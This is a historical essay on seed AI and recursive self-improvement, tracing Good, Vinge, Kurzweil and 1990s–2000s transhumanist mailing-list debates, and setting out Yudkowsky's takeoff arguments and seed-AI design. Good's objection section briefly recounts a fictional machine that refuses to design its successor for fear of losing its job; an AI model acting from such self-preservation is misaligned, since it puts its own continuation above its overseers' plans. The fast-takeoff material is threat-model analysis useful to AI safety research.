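# Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and the rival AI designs of the transhumanist community

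## The transhumanist mailing lists and the idea of a Singularity

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts below human level and can understand, modify and improve its own design. The idea took shape in the late 1990s on e-mail lists for transhumanists, people who think humanity should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies and minds. Some members argued that such a program could bring about a Singularity, the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to people today. A handful had their own designs, and several believed theirs would be the one to succeed. They disagreed about what the program should contain at the start, how it should improve and how fast it would do so. They started from the same two older texts, one by a statistician and one by a mathematician who also wrote science fiction.

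### Good and Vinge

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

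Good answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people could already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but replied that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good wrote that such a machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This was the closest he came to describing a seed AI. He mostly pictured a series of separate machines, each designing the next.

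He gave no detailed design, but he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a very large artificial neural network and that its instructors would teach it much as people teach a child, by reward and punishment. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He did not estimate how much harder each improvement would be than the one before. If the difficulty rises fast enough, a machine can design a slightly better successor without starting an explosion, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

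The mailing lists took the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In the *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online event for science-fiction readers, he recalled using the word in this sense at an AI conference in 1982 and then in the magazine *Omni* in 1983. His fullest statement of the idea was *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium in March of that year. In it, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

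Vinge listed four routes:

- computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, do the same
- interfaces so close that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The first three depend largely on hardware, and Vinge based his date on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous decades. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely much easier than building pure AI, since humans already embody solutions to the hardest development problems. The people who later designed seed AIs accepted his overall conclusion but pursued pure AI, the approach he considered harder.

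Vinge called the event a singularity because he thought forecasting would fail there. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection lets them. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would exceed people roughly as people exceed animals, and models of the future drawn from human history would stop working. If he was wrong, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it.

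Vinge distinguished his idea from that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had earlier spoken of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to mean normal progress. He himself considered the superhuman mind essential to the Singularity, and thought that progress without it would only produce a glut of technical riches.

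### The lists and the institute

Many of the people who took Vinge seriously met on the Extropians list, the main transhumanist e-mail list of the 1990s. Max More, one of the earliest transhumanist writers, said in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002) that he had started from a dissatisfaction with the limits of human wisdom, emotional development and physical capability. People in any profession could share that dissatisfaction, and the list's members came from several. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The argument moved to the Extropians list in September for two weeks of open debate, as Hanson recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) disputed, among other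 things, whether people could understand a posthuman at all. They included Damien Broderick, who signed a later post, *Singularity at Asimov's*, as a senior fellow in the English department at the University of Melbourne, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist.

People probably discussed AI design on such lists because they had few other places to do so. Good had already found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction. The mathematician Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company, described the AI programs then in practical use as intelligent only in narrow domains. Goertzel (2002) contrasted them with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), an AI able to handle roughly the range of mental tasks that people can. Many people on the mailing lists expected AGI within their lifetimes, so they had a much stronger reason to argue about how to build it than university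 departments working on narrow programs did. The lists were also open to anyone who could write a good argument.

Yudkowsky soon decided that talk was not enough, and in April 1999 he announced a new list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) described the Extropians as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But members kept complaining that the discussion rarely reached practical matters, that nobody taking part had the resources to act, and that too many posts were poor. On the new list, people would have to apply for membership and could discuss only immediate choices. Yudkowsky left questions of ethics, and of whether a given future was desirable, to the Extropians. Applicants needed no degree; a good first post or a link to earlier writing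 would do. He said the pool had too much intelligence relative to its money, so he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" with a mild interest. His sample topics included comments on Webmind, the AI system that Goertzel's company was building.

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a plan to use open-source AI development to spark the growth of an AI industry, with 2010 as the target date if work began soon (*SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, 2000). In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he called it the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity and wrote, "I intend to spend my life making it real."

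The first message on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", followed on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, for people who preferred advanced questions to repeating the basics. It became the place where the designers presented their systems and criticised one another's.

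In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur who had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians list, and he was the kind of backer the 1999 announcement had asked for. Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice to donors, that the institute was analysing seed AI and "Friendly AI", his term for an AI whose goals stay good for people as it improves itself, and was urging other AI projects to take up Friendly AI. Its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity. To intend this, the institute had to believe that the Singularity depended on somebody's work, but the best-known writer on the subject gave people little reason to believe that.

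### A trend or an event

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of systems for reading text and recognising speech, argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that most forecasters extend the present rate of progress in a straight line, whereas technology has historically grown exponentially. He estimated that the twenty-first century will bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at today's rate. In the June 2002 chat with Vinge, he expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person, and that technology would "tear the fabric of human understanding" around the mid-2040s. He said that his trends had continued smoothly through wars and depressions, and that only a total disaster would stop them.

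A programmer in the audience asked which projects he could help with. Kurzweil named none, and replied that the Singularity emerges from many thousands of smaller advances on many fronts.

Yudkowsky, who was also in the audience, asked how superintelligent AI could arrive in 2029 and the Singularity only a decade or more later. Kurzweil answered that passing the Turing test would not transform history at once, because the machines would still have to multiply, grow into true superintelligences and combine with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky also asked what the two guests would say to the first team to build a self-improving AI if its members were in the chatroom. Kurzweil doubted that there was such a clear threshold and suggested telling them "Respect your elders". Vinge said that arms races against the clock seemed the most likely to end in disaster.

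A few days later, when the matter came up on SL4, Goertzel said that Kurzweil was helping people to understand the Singularity and surely hoped to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil only wanted to predict it. He argued that if doing X makes a good Singularity more likely, then without X the Singularity might go wrong or fail to happen. Kurzweil, who was defending its inevitability, would see this as weakening his case. He would therefore argue against every X, including the suggestion that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner than copying the brain region by region.

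Yudkowsky also objected to Kurzweil's account of what happens after machines match human intelligence. At a recent conference he had asked Kurzweil why AIs thinking a million times faster than people would not speed up the development of technology. Kurzweil had answered that such AIs were another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky pointed out that in Kurzweil's timeline, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain, and a decade later it buys that of a thousand. That is one doubling a year, and the pace doesn't change when machines begin to outthink the engineers. He concluded that what Kurzweil called the Singularity was "the ordinary progress of technology".

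Yudkowsky was describing an opponent, and he was guessing when he attributed Kurzweil's views to what is easy to defend on television. But the chat supports his main point. Kurzweil said there that machines would soar past human intelligence, and immediately added that this was "merely" how technology would go on growing exponentially. Still, his answer about the gap after 2029 makes sense as a forecast of a "soft" takeoff of about fifteen years. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. It is soft if it lasts years or decades and "hard" if it lasts hours to months.

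Which meaning of "Singularity" was right mattered a great deal to anyone with an unbuilt AI design. On Kurzweil's view, the curve would stay the same if any one project disappeared. Yudkowsky dated the Singularity from the moment when any greater-than-human intelligence exists. Somebody has to build that intelligence, and if it then improves itself faster than anyone can catch up, its builder's choices determine what happens afterward. A working design would then be the most important thing anyone on the list could produce, and a flawed one might be the most dangerous. Vinge's position was compatible with this view. He thought competition made the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all, but he compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, and believed people could still choose the initial conditions.

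Not everyone on the lists agreed that the first superhuman mind would necessarily change the world. When list member Stirling Westrup asked whose definition of the Singularity Yudkowsky was using, Goertzel (2001) replied in *FW: Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald* that it was not his own. He objected that such a mind could conceivably appear without far-reaching effects for humanity, and cited a Stanislaw Lem story about an AI. Yudkowsky had already reported in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, in October 2000, that Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to grow slowly, inside a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that takeoff would be very rapid, or at least that designers should prepare for that possibility.

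### The designers

By 2002 the person with a plan for a superhuman mind was a familiar enough figure to be a joke. When someone quoted a claim to have a prototype design for a machine perhaps 50,000 million times smarter than the human brain, due in 2010, a member of the Extropians list replied in *Re: New Scientist Note: Singularity by 2010?*: "Uh-oh. Another 'I can build a brainnnnn!' type." Four designers had more to offer than a number and a date:

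- Yudkowsky, who wanted an AI that understands its own design well enough to rewrite it.
- Goertzel, who took a doctorate in mathematics in 1989 and who, in *RE: Seed AI (was: How hard a Singularity?)* (2002), expected his Novamente system to pick up ways of thinking through interaction with people in shared environments.
- Bill Hibbard, who argued in *Re: New Singularity-relevant book* (2002) that machines must learn intelligent behaviour by reinforcement, as brains do, because nobody can program it in.
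- Hugo de Garis, who hoped to evolve artificial brains and who, according to a list member in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000), was "just waiting for faster processing".

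## Why a self-improving AI was expected to take off quickly

Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for a fast takeoff. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that a seed AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it ran out of hardware or became clever enough to create nanotechnology.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002, printed in 2007), Yudkowsky described a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-improvement is recursive when each gain also raises the ability to make further gains. Yudkowsky warned against treating this as an easy way to get AI. A program with no intelligence can't improve itself, so its builders must first give it some general intelligence through ordinary design work. In February 2002 he guessed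 that this would take 80% of the effort, with 10% for making the result self-improving and 10% for making it Friendly.

Some later writers used the term "seed AI" more strictly. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Seed AI*, last updated in 2020, defines it as an AGI that rewrites its own code "without human intervention". Yudkowsky, however, expected the programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, with the AI adding small improvements.

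### One cycle of self-improvement

Suppose the program contains a routine that looks up concepts in memory. It inspects the routine, works out what it is for, and proposes a change, such as keeping the concepts in an array, where it can jump straight to any item, instead of a linked list, where it has to follow a chain from one item to the next. It then measures how fast each version finds a concept and how useful the concept turns out to be, and adopts the new version if it performs better. Because the program uses this routine whenever it thinks, including about its own code, the improvement makes it slightly more able when it starts the next cycle.

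The data structures and both measures come from Yudkowsky, who wrote that no AI in 2002 could have worked out unaided what an array and a linked list have in common. He called the longer-term effect "self-encapsulation". Once the AI has improved a component, the AI is partly the cause of that component, so a later improvement anywhere in the AI may let it improve the component again. A second round of gains doesn't guarantee a third, and if the AI has reworked only a few small parts of itself, the further gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve.

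Testing is easy in this example because lookup speed is easy to measure. It is much harder to establish whether a new version is more intelligent overall, and *Levels of AI self improvement* lists measuring intelligence and testing new versions among the intrinsic difficulties of the process. In 2002 a member of the Extropians list asked how an AI could carry out a plan to enhance itself if the effects would appear decades later and it could not yet compute them. Yudkowsky's paper partly answers this question. At first, the AI would work only on small parts of itself, using simple measures that the programmers had supplied. But the takeoff depends on later cycles, in which the AI changes how it thinks, and he offered no comparable measure for those.

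Even if every step of the cycle works, takeoff will be fast only if other conditions hold. Intelligence must be able to design minds, and the AI must be able to use its access to its own code. Each gain must speed up the next, returns must not fall too fast, and the whole cycle must run at machine speed.

### Designing minds is a task that intelligence can do

Good had taken this for granted, but Yudkowsky argued for it. If people managed to build an AI of roughly human ability, he reasoned, they would have solved the programming problem of improving that AI. He thought it "the height of biological chauvinism" to claim that an equally intelligent machine could never solve the same problem.

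*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) sets out the case against this expectation before rejecting it. Researchers had been trying to build programs that learn without limit since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose proposal listed self-improvement as a topic, but every program had eventually stopped improving. Many people in the field had come to call this hope a "bootstrap fallacy". Animals also learn only up to a limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People may have a limit too. Even if we can build a mind equal to ours, and that mind can build another equal to itself, it doesn't follow that either mind could build a better one.

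Hall's best reply to the claim that improvement must stop was to point to the scientific community. Individual scientists have limited memories, grow old and die, but science has no obvious limit on what it can learn, and it has replaced its own basic ideas many times. A machine with human-level intelligence could emulate a whole scientific community, so it wouldn't need a higher limit than a person has. I think this is a good reply, but it gives little support to a quick takeoff, because science took centuries. Hall also suspected that the average human mind falls just short of the level required. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off.

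On SL4, Eugene Leitl raised a more practical limit. He wrote that one person can build a system only up to a certain complexity, and that a team's ceiling is not dramatically higher. Samantha Atkins replied that engineers get past the ceiling by breaking a problem into subsystems that each fall below it. Plenty of large software has been built this way. But the method would be harder to apply to the kind of seed AI Yudkowsky wanted if, as he believed, a mind consists of interdependent subsystems.

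### The AI can reach its own code

People can think about their thoughts but cannot inspect or rewire individual neurons, whereas a program can read its own source code. It may not understand what it reads, however. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a "chicken-and-egg limit" on using an AI's intelligence to help build the AI, because a less intelligent AI can understand only smaller parts of itself.

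He replied that the AI might not need to match people in general intelligence before it beat them at programming, because it would suit the work better. His paper lists several advantages that a mind other than a human one might have, besides its speed:

- A sense for code. People write programs like a blind painter who puts down one pixel at a time. If the programmers learned how to build senses for an AI, they could give it one that perceives code as directly as people see shapes.
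- Control over its own thinking. People cannot observe how they form a memory or reinforce a skill, so they cannot deliberately change how they do it.
- A mixture of deliberate and automatic thought. Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov connecting his brain to a computer and writing search programs that fed into his intuition about the board.
- New hardware. The prefrontal capacity of the human line grew about sixfold over five million years. At one doubling every 18 months, computing power grows sixfold in 3.9 years.
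- Pooling. AIs could share memories and skills directly, or the builders could put all their hardware into one large mind. Six people have an advantage over one person, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.
- Freedom from evolution's limits. Evolution struggles to make two changes that help only in combination, whereas a programmer does so routinely.

Yudkowsky thought humans had some advantages over machines. People have about a hundred trillion synapses working in parallel, and human minds have a long record of working. He also warned that a real AI would not necessarily inherit the strengths of ordinary computer programs. Most of the machine advantages he listed are plausible as things a designer could attempt. The sense for code matters most to the argument because it would let a fairly weak AI start improving itself, but nobody had built one.

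In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect machine intelligence to develop socially, among many minds, as in earlier evolutionary transitions. Yudkowsky meant his chimpanzee comparison to answer this kind of view. He argued that people cooperate on hard problems because no one can build a bigger person. This is a reason to think one large mind could do well, but many separate AIs working together could also improve AI quickly.

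### Each gain speeds up the next

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the period of GPT-4, gives chip design as an example of a feedback loop that has not produced uncontrolled improvement. Chip designers use software that runs on earlier chips, and better chips run that software faster. Teaching is another example, because teachers learn from other teachers, yet the quality of teaching has not run away. An argument that a self-improving AI would take off quickly therefore has to explain why AI would be different.

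Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing weak from strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, an unchanging process works on a growing store of material. His main example is human culture, which has grown roughly exponentially because new knowledge makes it easier to acquire more, while human brains have hardly changed. Human evolution worked in much the same way. Adaptations for language and intelligence opened up further possibilities and strengthened the selection pressure for intelligence, so development accelerated, but natural selection itself did not improve. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve the process that produces them. On this view, the examples of chips and teachers apply only to weak self-improvement, because the people involved keep the same brains.

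The distinction came up on SL4 in February 2002, in a thread about milestones for seed AI. Goertzel had proposed three grades of self-modification, which he called a crude categorisation:

1. A human brain keeps its low-level learning methods fixed but learns and changes its higher-level ones.
2. An "uber-brain" could also add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct signals.
3. A brain that could rebuild itself at the molecular level might replace its neurons with entirely different structures.

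Yudkowsky associated the human brain with weak self-improvement and both imaginary brains with strong self-improvement. He saw the difference between the imaginary brains as the difference between consciously changing the contents of one's mind and consciously changing one's source code.

In the same message he cautioned against expecting a seed AI to grow exponentially. Culture and evolution had grown roughly exponentially, but a powerful process of constant strength had driven both from the start. A seed AI would start out weak, so its growth might be slower than exponential at first and faster once the improving process had become powerful. This account is more careful than the usual picture of an intelligence explosion as a smooth, ever steeper curve, and it implies that human programmers would do almost all the early work.

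Christian Szegedy doubted that Goertzel's grades meant much, because almost any reasonably complex system is a universal computer. In principle, each of the three brains could compute whatever the others could, so they could differ only in efficiency. To show such a difference, Goertzel would have to describe relevant tasks precisely, define a measure of efficiency and demonstrate that the grades scored differently on it. Szegedy thought he was very unlikely to succeed, because in most cases it is almost impossible to prove that a system needs at least a certain time for a task.

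Goertzel had said that he might work out a mathematical version the following month. In March, *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) instead offered "rough informal definitions". Goertzel wrote that formal versions were possible but involved arbitrary decisions, and that nobody had yet used them in a calculation or proof. This did not meet Szegedy's requirements. Szegedy's objection also applies to strong self-improvement, because an AI may be able to change everything about itself without getting any better at a task that matters.

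A self-improving AI can become faster without becoming better at finding further improvements. A compiler turns the code that people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also arranges those instructions to run faster. An AI might spend 100 hours looking for ways to improve its compiler and find one that doubles the speed of everything it compiles. It then recompiles itself, including the compiler, and searches again. The second search takes only 50 hours, but it applies the same rules to code they have already improved, so the AI finds nothing more and stays at twice its original speed.

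Now imagine a different AI that also needs 100 hours to find its first speed-up, but learns from each success how to search better, so that an equally hard search takes a fifth less time. What happens next depends on how much harder the remaining speed-ups are to find:

| Difficulty of each new speed-up | Hours for the first three searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 100, 80, 64 | The searches keep getting shorter, and any number of them fits into 500 hours |
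| 25% harder than the last | 100, 100, 100 | Speed-ups arrive at a steady rate |
| 50% harder than the last | 100, 120, 144 | Speed-ups arrive ever more slowly |

The AI improves its own ability to improve in all three cases, but it runs away only in the first.

Yudkowsky similarly used the optimising compiler as the lowest of four stages of self-improvement. At that stage, an AI applies rigid routines until they find nothing more to improve. In the second stage, it can search for more improvements, but needs exponentially more computing power to get steady gains. In the third, it can always see many possible improvements, but only the programmers can make it intelligent enough to find new kinds. In the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it intelligent enough to do so. A later SL4 message made the same distinction between optimisations that reach a result faster and changes that alter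 which results the system explores.

### The returns do not fall too fast

The early arguments for a fast takeoff were the thinnest. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) described self-improvement in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the available computing hardware, which is fixed or capped in the short term. Efficiency is how much intelligence the AI gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence. The AI stalls at a bottleneck if each gain in intelligence brings only a tiny gain in efficiency, but it reaches what Yudkowsky called the Transcend Point if the gains are large enough to keep the cycle going.

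He thought the AI would reach that point once it understood its own architecture, which he expected to be the last bottleneck, though he called this "just a guess". With that understanding, it could write itself new abilities instead of only optimising the parts it had. He cited Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO as a precedent for stalling before that point, because it modified its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains for itself.

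On the Extropians list that year, Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI would develop in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks, with slow improvement only when people intervened or added hardware. He reasoned that a gain in intelligence either leads to further gains or doesn't. But slow improvement is possible too. In the compiler example, an AI whose speed-ups get 25% harder each time improves at a steady rate. An exact balance between the AI's speed and the difficulty of the next speed-up would be a coincidence, but if the two nearly balanced, each search would take only slightly more or less time than the last, and progress could look steady for a long time.

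Max More accepted that human-level AI would arrive but doubted that drastically superintelligent AI would immediately follow. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. He admitted that, since all people have roughly the same level of intelligence, it was not unreasonable to guess that AIs would stop there too. He replied that the human brain is wired by a much simpler process that genes direct, not by human intelligence. If there is a bottleneck, it lies in that process, which tells us little about a mind that redesigns itself. He still thought that an AI with exactly the wrong amount of hardware could remain at the human level for years, but for no more than ten.

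By 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing more confidently that it would be too much of a coincidence for AI to stop improving at the human level. He reasoned that people are merely the first on their evolutionary line to become clever enough to study evolution, so there is no reason to expect the limits of intelligence to lie exactly at their level. This seems right about the ultimate limits, but an AI that learns from people has a reason to slow down near their level. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues that human writing is unlikely to take language models (AIs trained on large amounts of text) past human ability, though it allows that a model might get further by learning from data that other models generate.

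The same essay uses a factory to show how a feedback loop can exist and still die out. A firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. It saves $300,000 a year, so it needs more than sixteen years to recover its money and can't use the savings to fund an accelerating series of improvements. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI's improvements would make it more intelligent, whereas the savings don't make the firm's engineers more intelligent. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish that a more intelligent engineer gains ability faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

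Yudkowsky compared the problem to a row of dominoes. Knowing how one domino falls does not tell you whether it will knock over two more or the entire row, since that depends on their arrangement. He conceded that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", or how fast progress would be beyond it. His later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the returns on reinvesting intelligence as the key issue. Even if those returns were poor, an AI could still become very capable. *Levels of AI self improvement* describes how small gains in hardware, learning and code could add up to a mild form of superintelligence despite diminishing returns in each.

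### The cycle runs at machine speed

Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips in 2002 could already carry out billions of sequential steps in that time. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might do simple, routine thinking orders of magnitude faster than people, and perhaps all of its thinking substantially faster. A self-improving AI also doesn't have to wait for someone else to improve it. In 1998, Yudkowsky had contrasted this with using technology to enhance human intelligence, where people improve the technology and the technology then improves people. The surgical methods he had in mind would take years and, to be really effective, would have to begin in infancy.

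Hall calculated that hardware progress alone would let the same software, on equally expensive machines, run 1,000 times as fast as a person ten years after the first human-level AI. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He treated whether the AI could improve without limit as a separate question, since a faster mind may have the same limits.

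The first seed AI might also be very slow, because the brain does an enormous amount of work in parallel and a computer has to use much of its speed to imitate that. Yudkowsky allowed that a crude first version might need a hundred times the power of a human brain, take up a tenth of the internet as it would be twenty years later, and still run "at glacial speeds". He thought this inefficiency would make the eventual takeoff sharper. Once the AI became as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence would occupy only 1% of the hardware, leaving the rest free for further improvement.

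Experiments are a more serious limit. As *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out, a huge workforce of AI researchers would still have to share the computing power available for testing their ideas. Better researchers might learn more from each experiment or use smaller models, so the limit is not absolute. How much it matters depends on how far an AI can improve itself by reasoning about its code. Yudkowsky pictured a program that understood its own design and could see why a change would help. Such a program would spend most of each cycle thinking, so a faster machine would speed up nearly all of it. If finding out whether a change helps takes a long and expensive test, the program would spend much of the cycle waiting for results.

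In *Milestones for GISAI*, a message about his design document *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff as a climb that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well beyond human intelligence. The definition did not mention speed, so a climb lasting twenty years would qualify, although most people would call that soft. He thought the climb would probably start after the AI had acquired a humanlike style of intelligence but well before it equalled people overall. For safety, though, he wanted designers to assume that it could start much earlier, even while the AI was still modifying itself without general intelligence. He believed he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff, but he did not know which were necessary.

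## Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI

Yudkowsky worked on his design for about four years. He put the first version, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, online in 1998, rewrote it in 2000 and later renamed it *General Intelligence and Seed AI*. His 2002 paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, sets out the theory behind it. Throughout, he thought of a mind as a large system of specialised parts that no single clever principle could replace, but he changed his estimate of how many people it would take to build one.

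### From a new industry to a private team

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that a mind was too complex for any one project to build on a realistic budget. A team working alone would spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools for writing them. He therefore wanted volunteers to develop the core architecture, which he called Aicore, as open-source software, the way others had developed the Linux operating system.

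Yudkowsky didn't want to rely on volunteers' enthusiasm, so the plan also included a product, an AI tool that would help programmers find mistakes and make software cheaper to write. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a significant saving would be enough to support an industry. Companies would write better applications for Aicore, and their computers would find improvements that everyone could share. The institute would then pay for the last step, a seed AI running on rented supercomputers. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first.

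The plan also called for a new programming language, Flare. Programmers usually store code as text, which another program has to parse before it can safely change it. Flare would store code as structured data, to which people and programs could attach notes. Yudkowsky warned that the purpose of such early technologies might not become clear until much later, when a compiler began to optimise itself. The AI would start as a separate debugging tool and later become part of the programs it worked on, until "the language itself has a certain amount of common sense".

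By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note calling much of the plan obsolete. The institute no longer intended to use open-source development, and he thought an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He said he expected to need fewer resources mainly because his understanding of seed AI had improved, as set out in the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but he did not cite any working program that had turned out easier to build than expected. He kept the old plan as a fallback.

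### What earlier AI had left out

Yudkowsky's confidence depended on his explanation of why AI research had failed. In the 2002 paper, he accused the field of "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain intelligence. Researchers had tried logic, then neural networks, then evolution, and dropped each when it didn't produce a mind. He compared a mind to a body, which stops working altogether when it loses its heart, rather than just becoming less efficient.

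Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake was to copy what people notice about their own thinking without building the processes underneath. He imagined engineers who don't know that a computer can add two 32-bit numbers by combining their bits according to a few rules. They write down every sum as a separate fact, so they need about 18 billion billion entries. They conclude that addition requires enormous amounts of common-sense knowledge and start projects to collect it.

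He thought many AI programs did the same with words. A program might contain a token called "hamburger", linked to other tokens such as "food". If someone replaced every name with a random code, no one could tell from the program which token had meant hamburger and which had meant chair. A person's idea of a hamburger is different, because the person can use it to recognise one by sight or smell.

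Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was partly unfair and did not prove that missing levels had caused AI's real troubles. The comparison does explain why adding more facts to such a program might never be enough. But several quite different designs could supply what was missing, and he still had to show that his would work.

### Five levels and one light bulb

Yudkowsky called his theory "deliberative general intelligence" and divided the mind into five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He introduced them with an example, meant as an illustration rather than evidence. He asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb without stopping to reason about it. He saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. Picturing it took him less than a second, so his neurons had time for fewer than 200 steps in a row.

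The lowest level is **code**, the program's functions and data structures. In a brain, this level consists of neurons. In the light-bulb example, it stores the picture but contains nothing about bulbs or triangles.

Much of Yudkowsky's advice on building a seed AI was about what not to write. Programmers normally work out how to solve a problem and then code that method, but Yudkowsky wanted to build a mind that could find the method itself.

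The legitimate work includes finding computer equivalents for what brains do in parallel. A brain may recall a memory by comparing what it sees with all its stored memories at once. This would be too slow on a computer, so Yudkowsky suggested "fuzzy hashing", which would give similar memories the same storage address. Finding the address would take a long chain of steps, which suits a fast computer better than a brain. Another difficulty is that changing one bit of a program often crashes it, while a small change to a network of neurons usually makes it only slightly worse.

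**Sensory modalities.** A modality is a system, such as sight, with layers of feature detectors. Each layer works on what the previous one found, so patches of light become edges, then surfaces, then objects. In Yudkowsky's theory, a modality also needs feature controllers, which work in the opposite direction. They start with a high-level feature, such as "pyramid", and fill in the surfaces and edges, so the mind can imagine things in the same space it uses for seeing them. In that space, the flat triangle conflicts with the solid bulb and becomes a pyramid.

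The brain has connections suitable for feature controllers. In cats, roughly ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station before it as run forward. But neuroscientists had not agreed on what the backward fibres were for, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the science did not establish the existence of feature controllers, which his theory required, though it allowed for them.

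Yudkowsky thought programmers could write this level by hand because it contains no knowledge of particular things. The visual cortex, for example, can detect edges and shading, but people have to learn about butterflies. An early AI wouldn't need human senses. He suggested building simpler ones for virtual worlds: a table of billiard balls, a 100-by-100 Go board, or some kind of program code. The AI would receive exact information about these worlds, so it wouldn't have to work out what was there from light or sound.

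The AI learns concepts from what its senses have recorded. Suppose it has to find out which objects open a lock, and the ones that work are all similar shades of red. It stores their average colour and the amount of variation as a "kernel", the pattern at the centre of a concept. It can then recognise another red object by checking whether its colour is close enough to the average. It can also imagine something as red by sending the average colour to its feature controllers. This is difficult because an imagined red lemon should keep its texture and shading instead of becoming a flat red patch.

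In the light-bulb example, "triangular" supplies the shape and "light bulb" supplies the glass. Since people know that sharp glass cuts, they imagine a pyramid with smooth edges.

Yudkowsky's more difficult example was the concept of five. The AI remembers a group of five things and pairs its members with those of a new group. If nothing is left over in either group, the new group also has five members. Allowing leftovers in the new group gives "at least five", and allowing them in the remembered group gives "at most five". A built-in counter would be much faster, but the AI couldn't take it apart to make new concepts, and the counter would count only the kinds of things its programmers had thought of.

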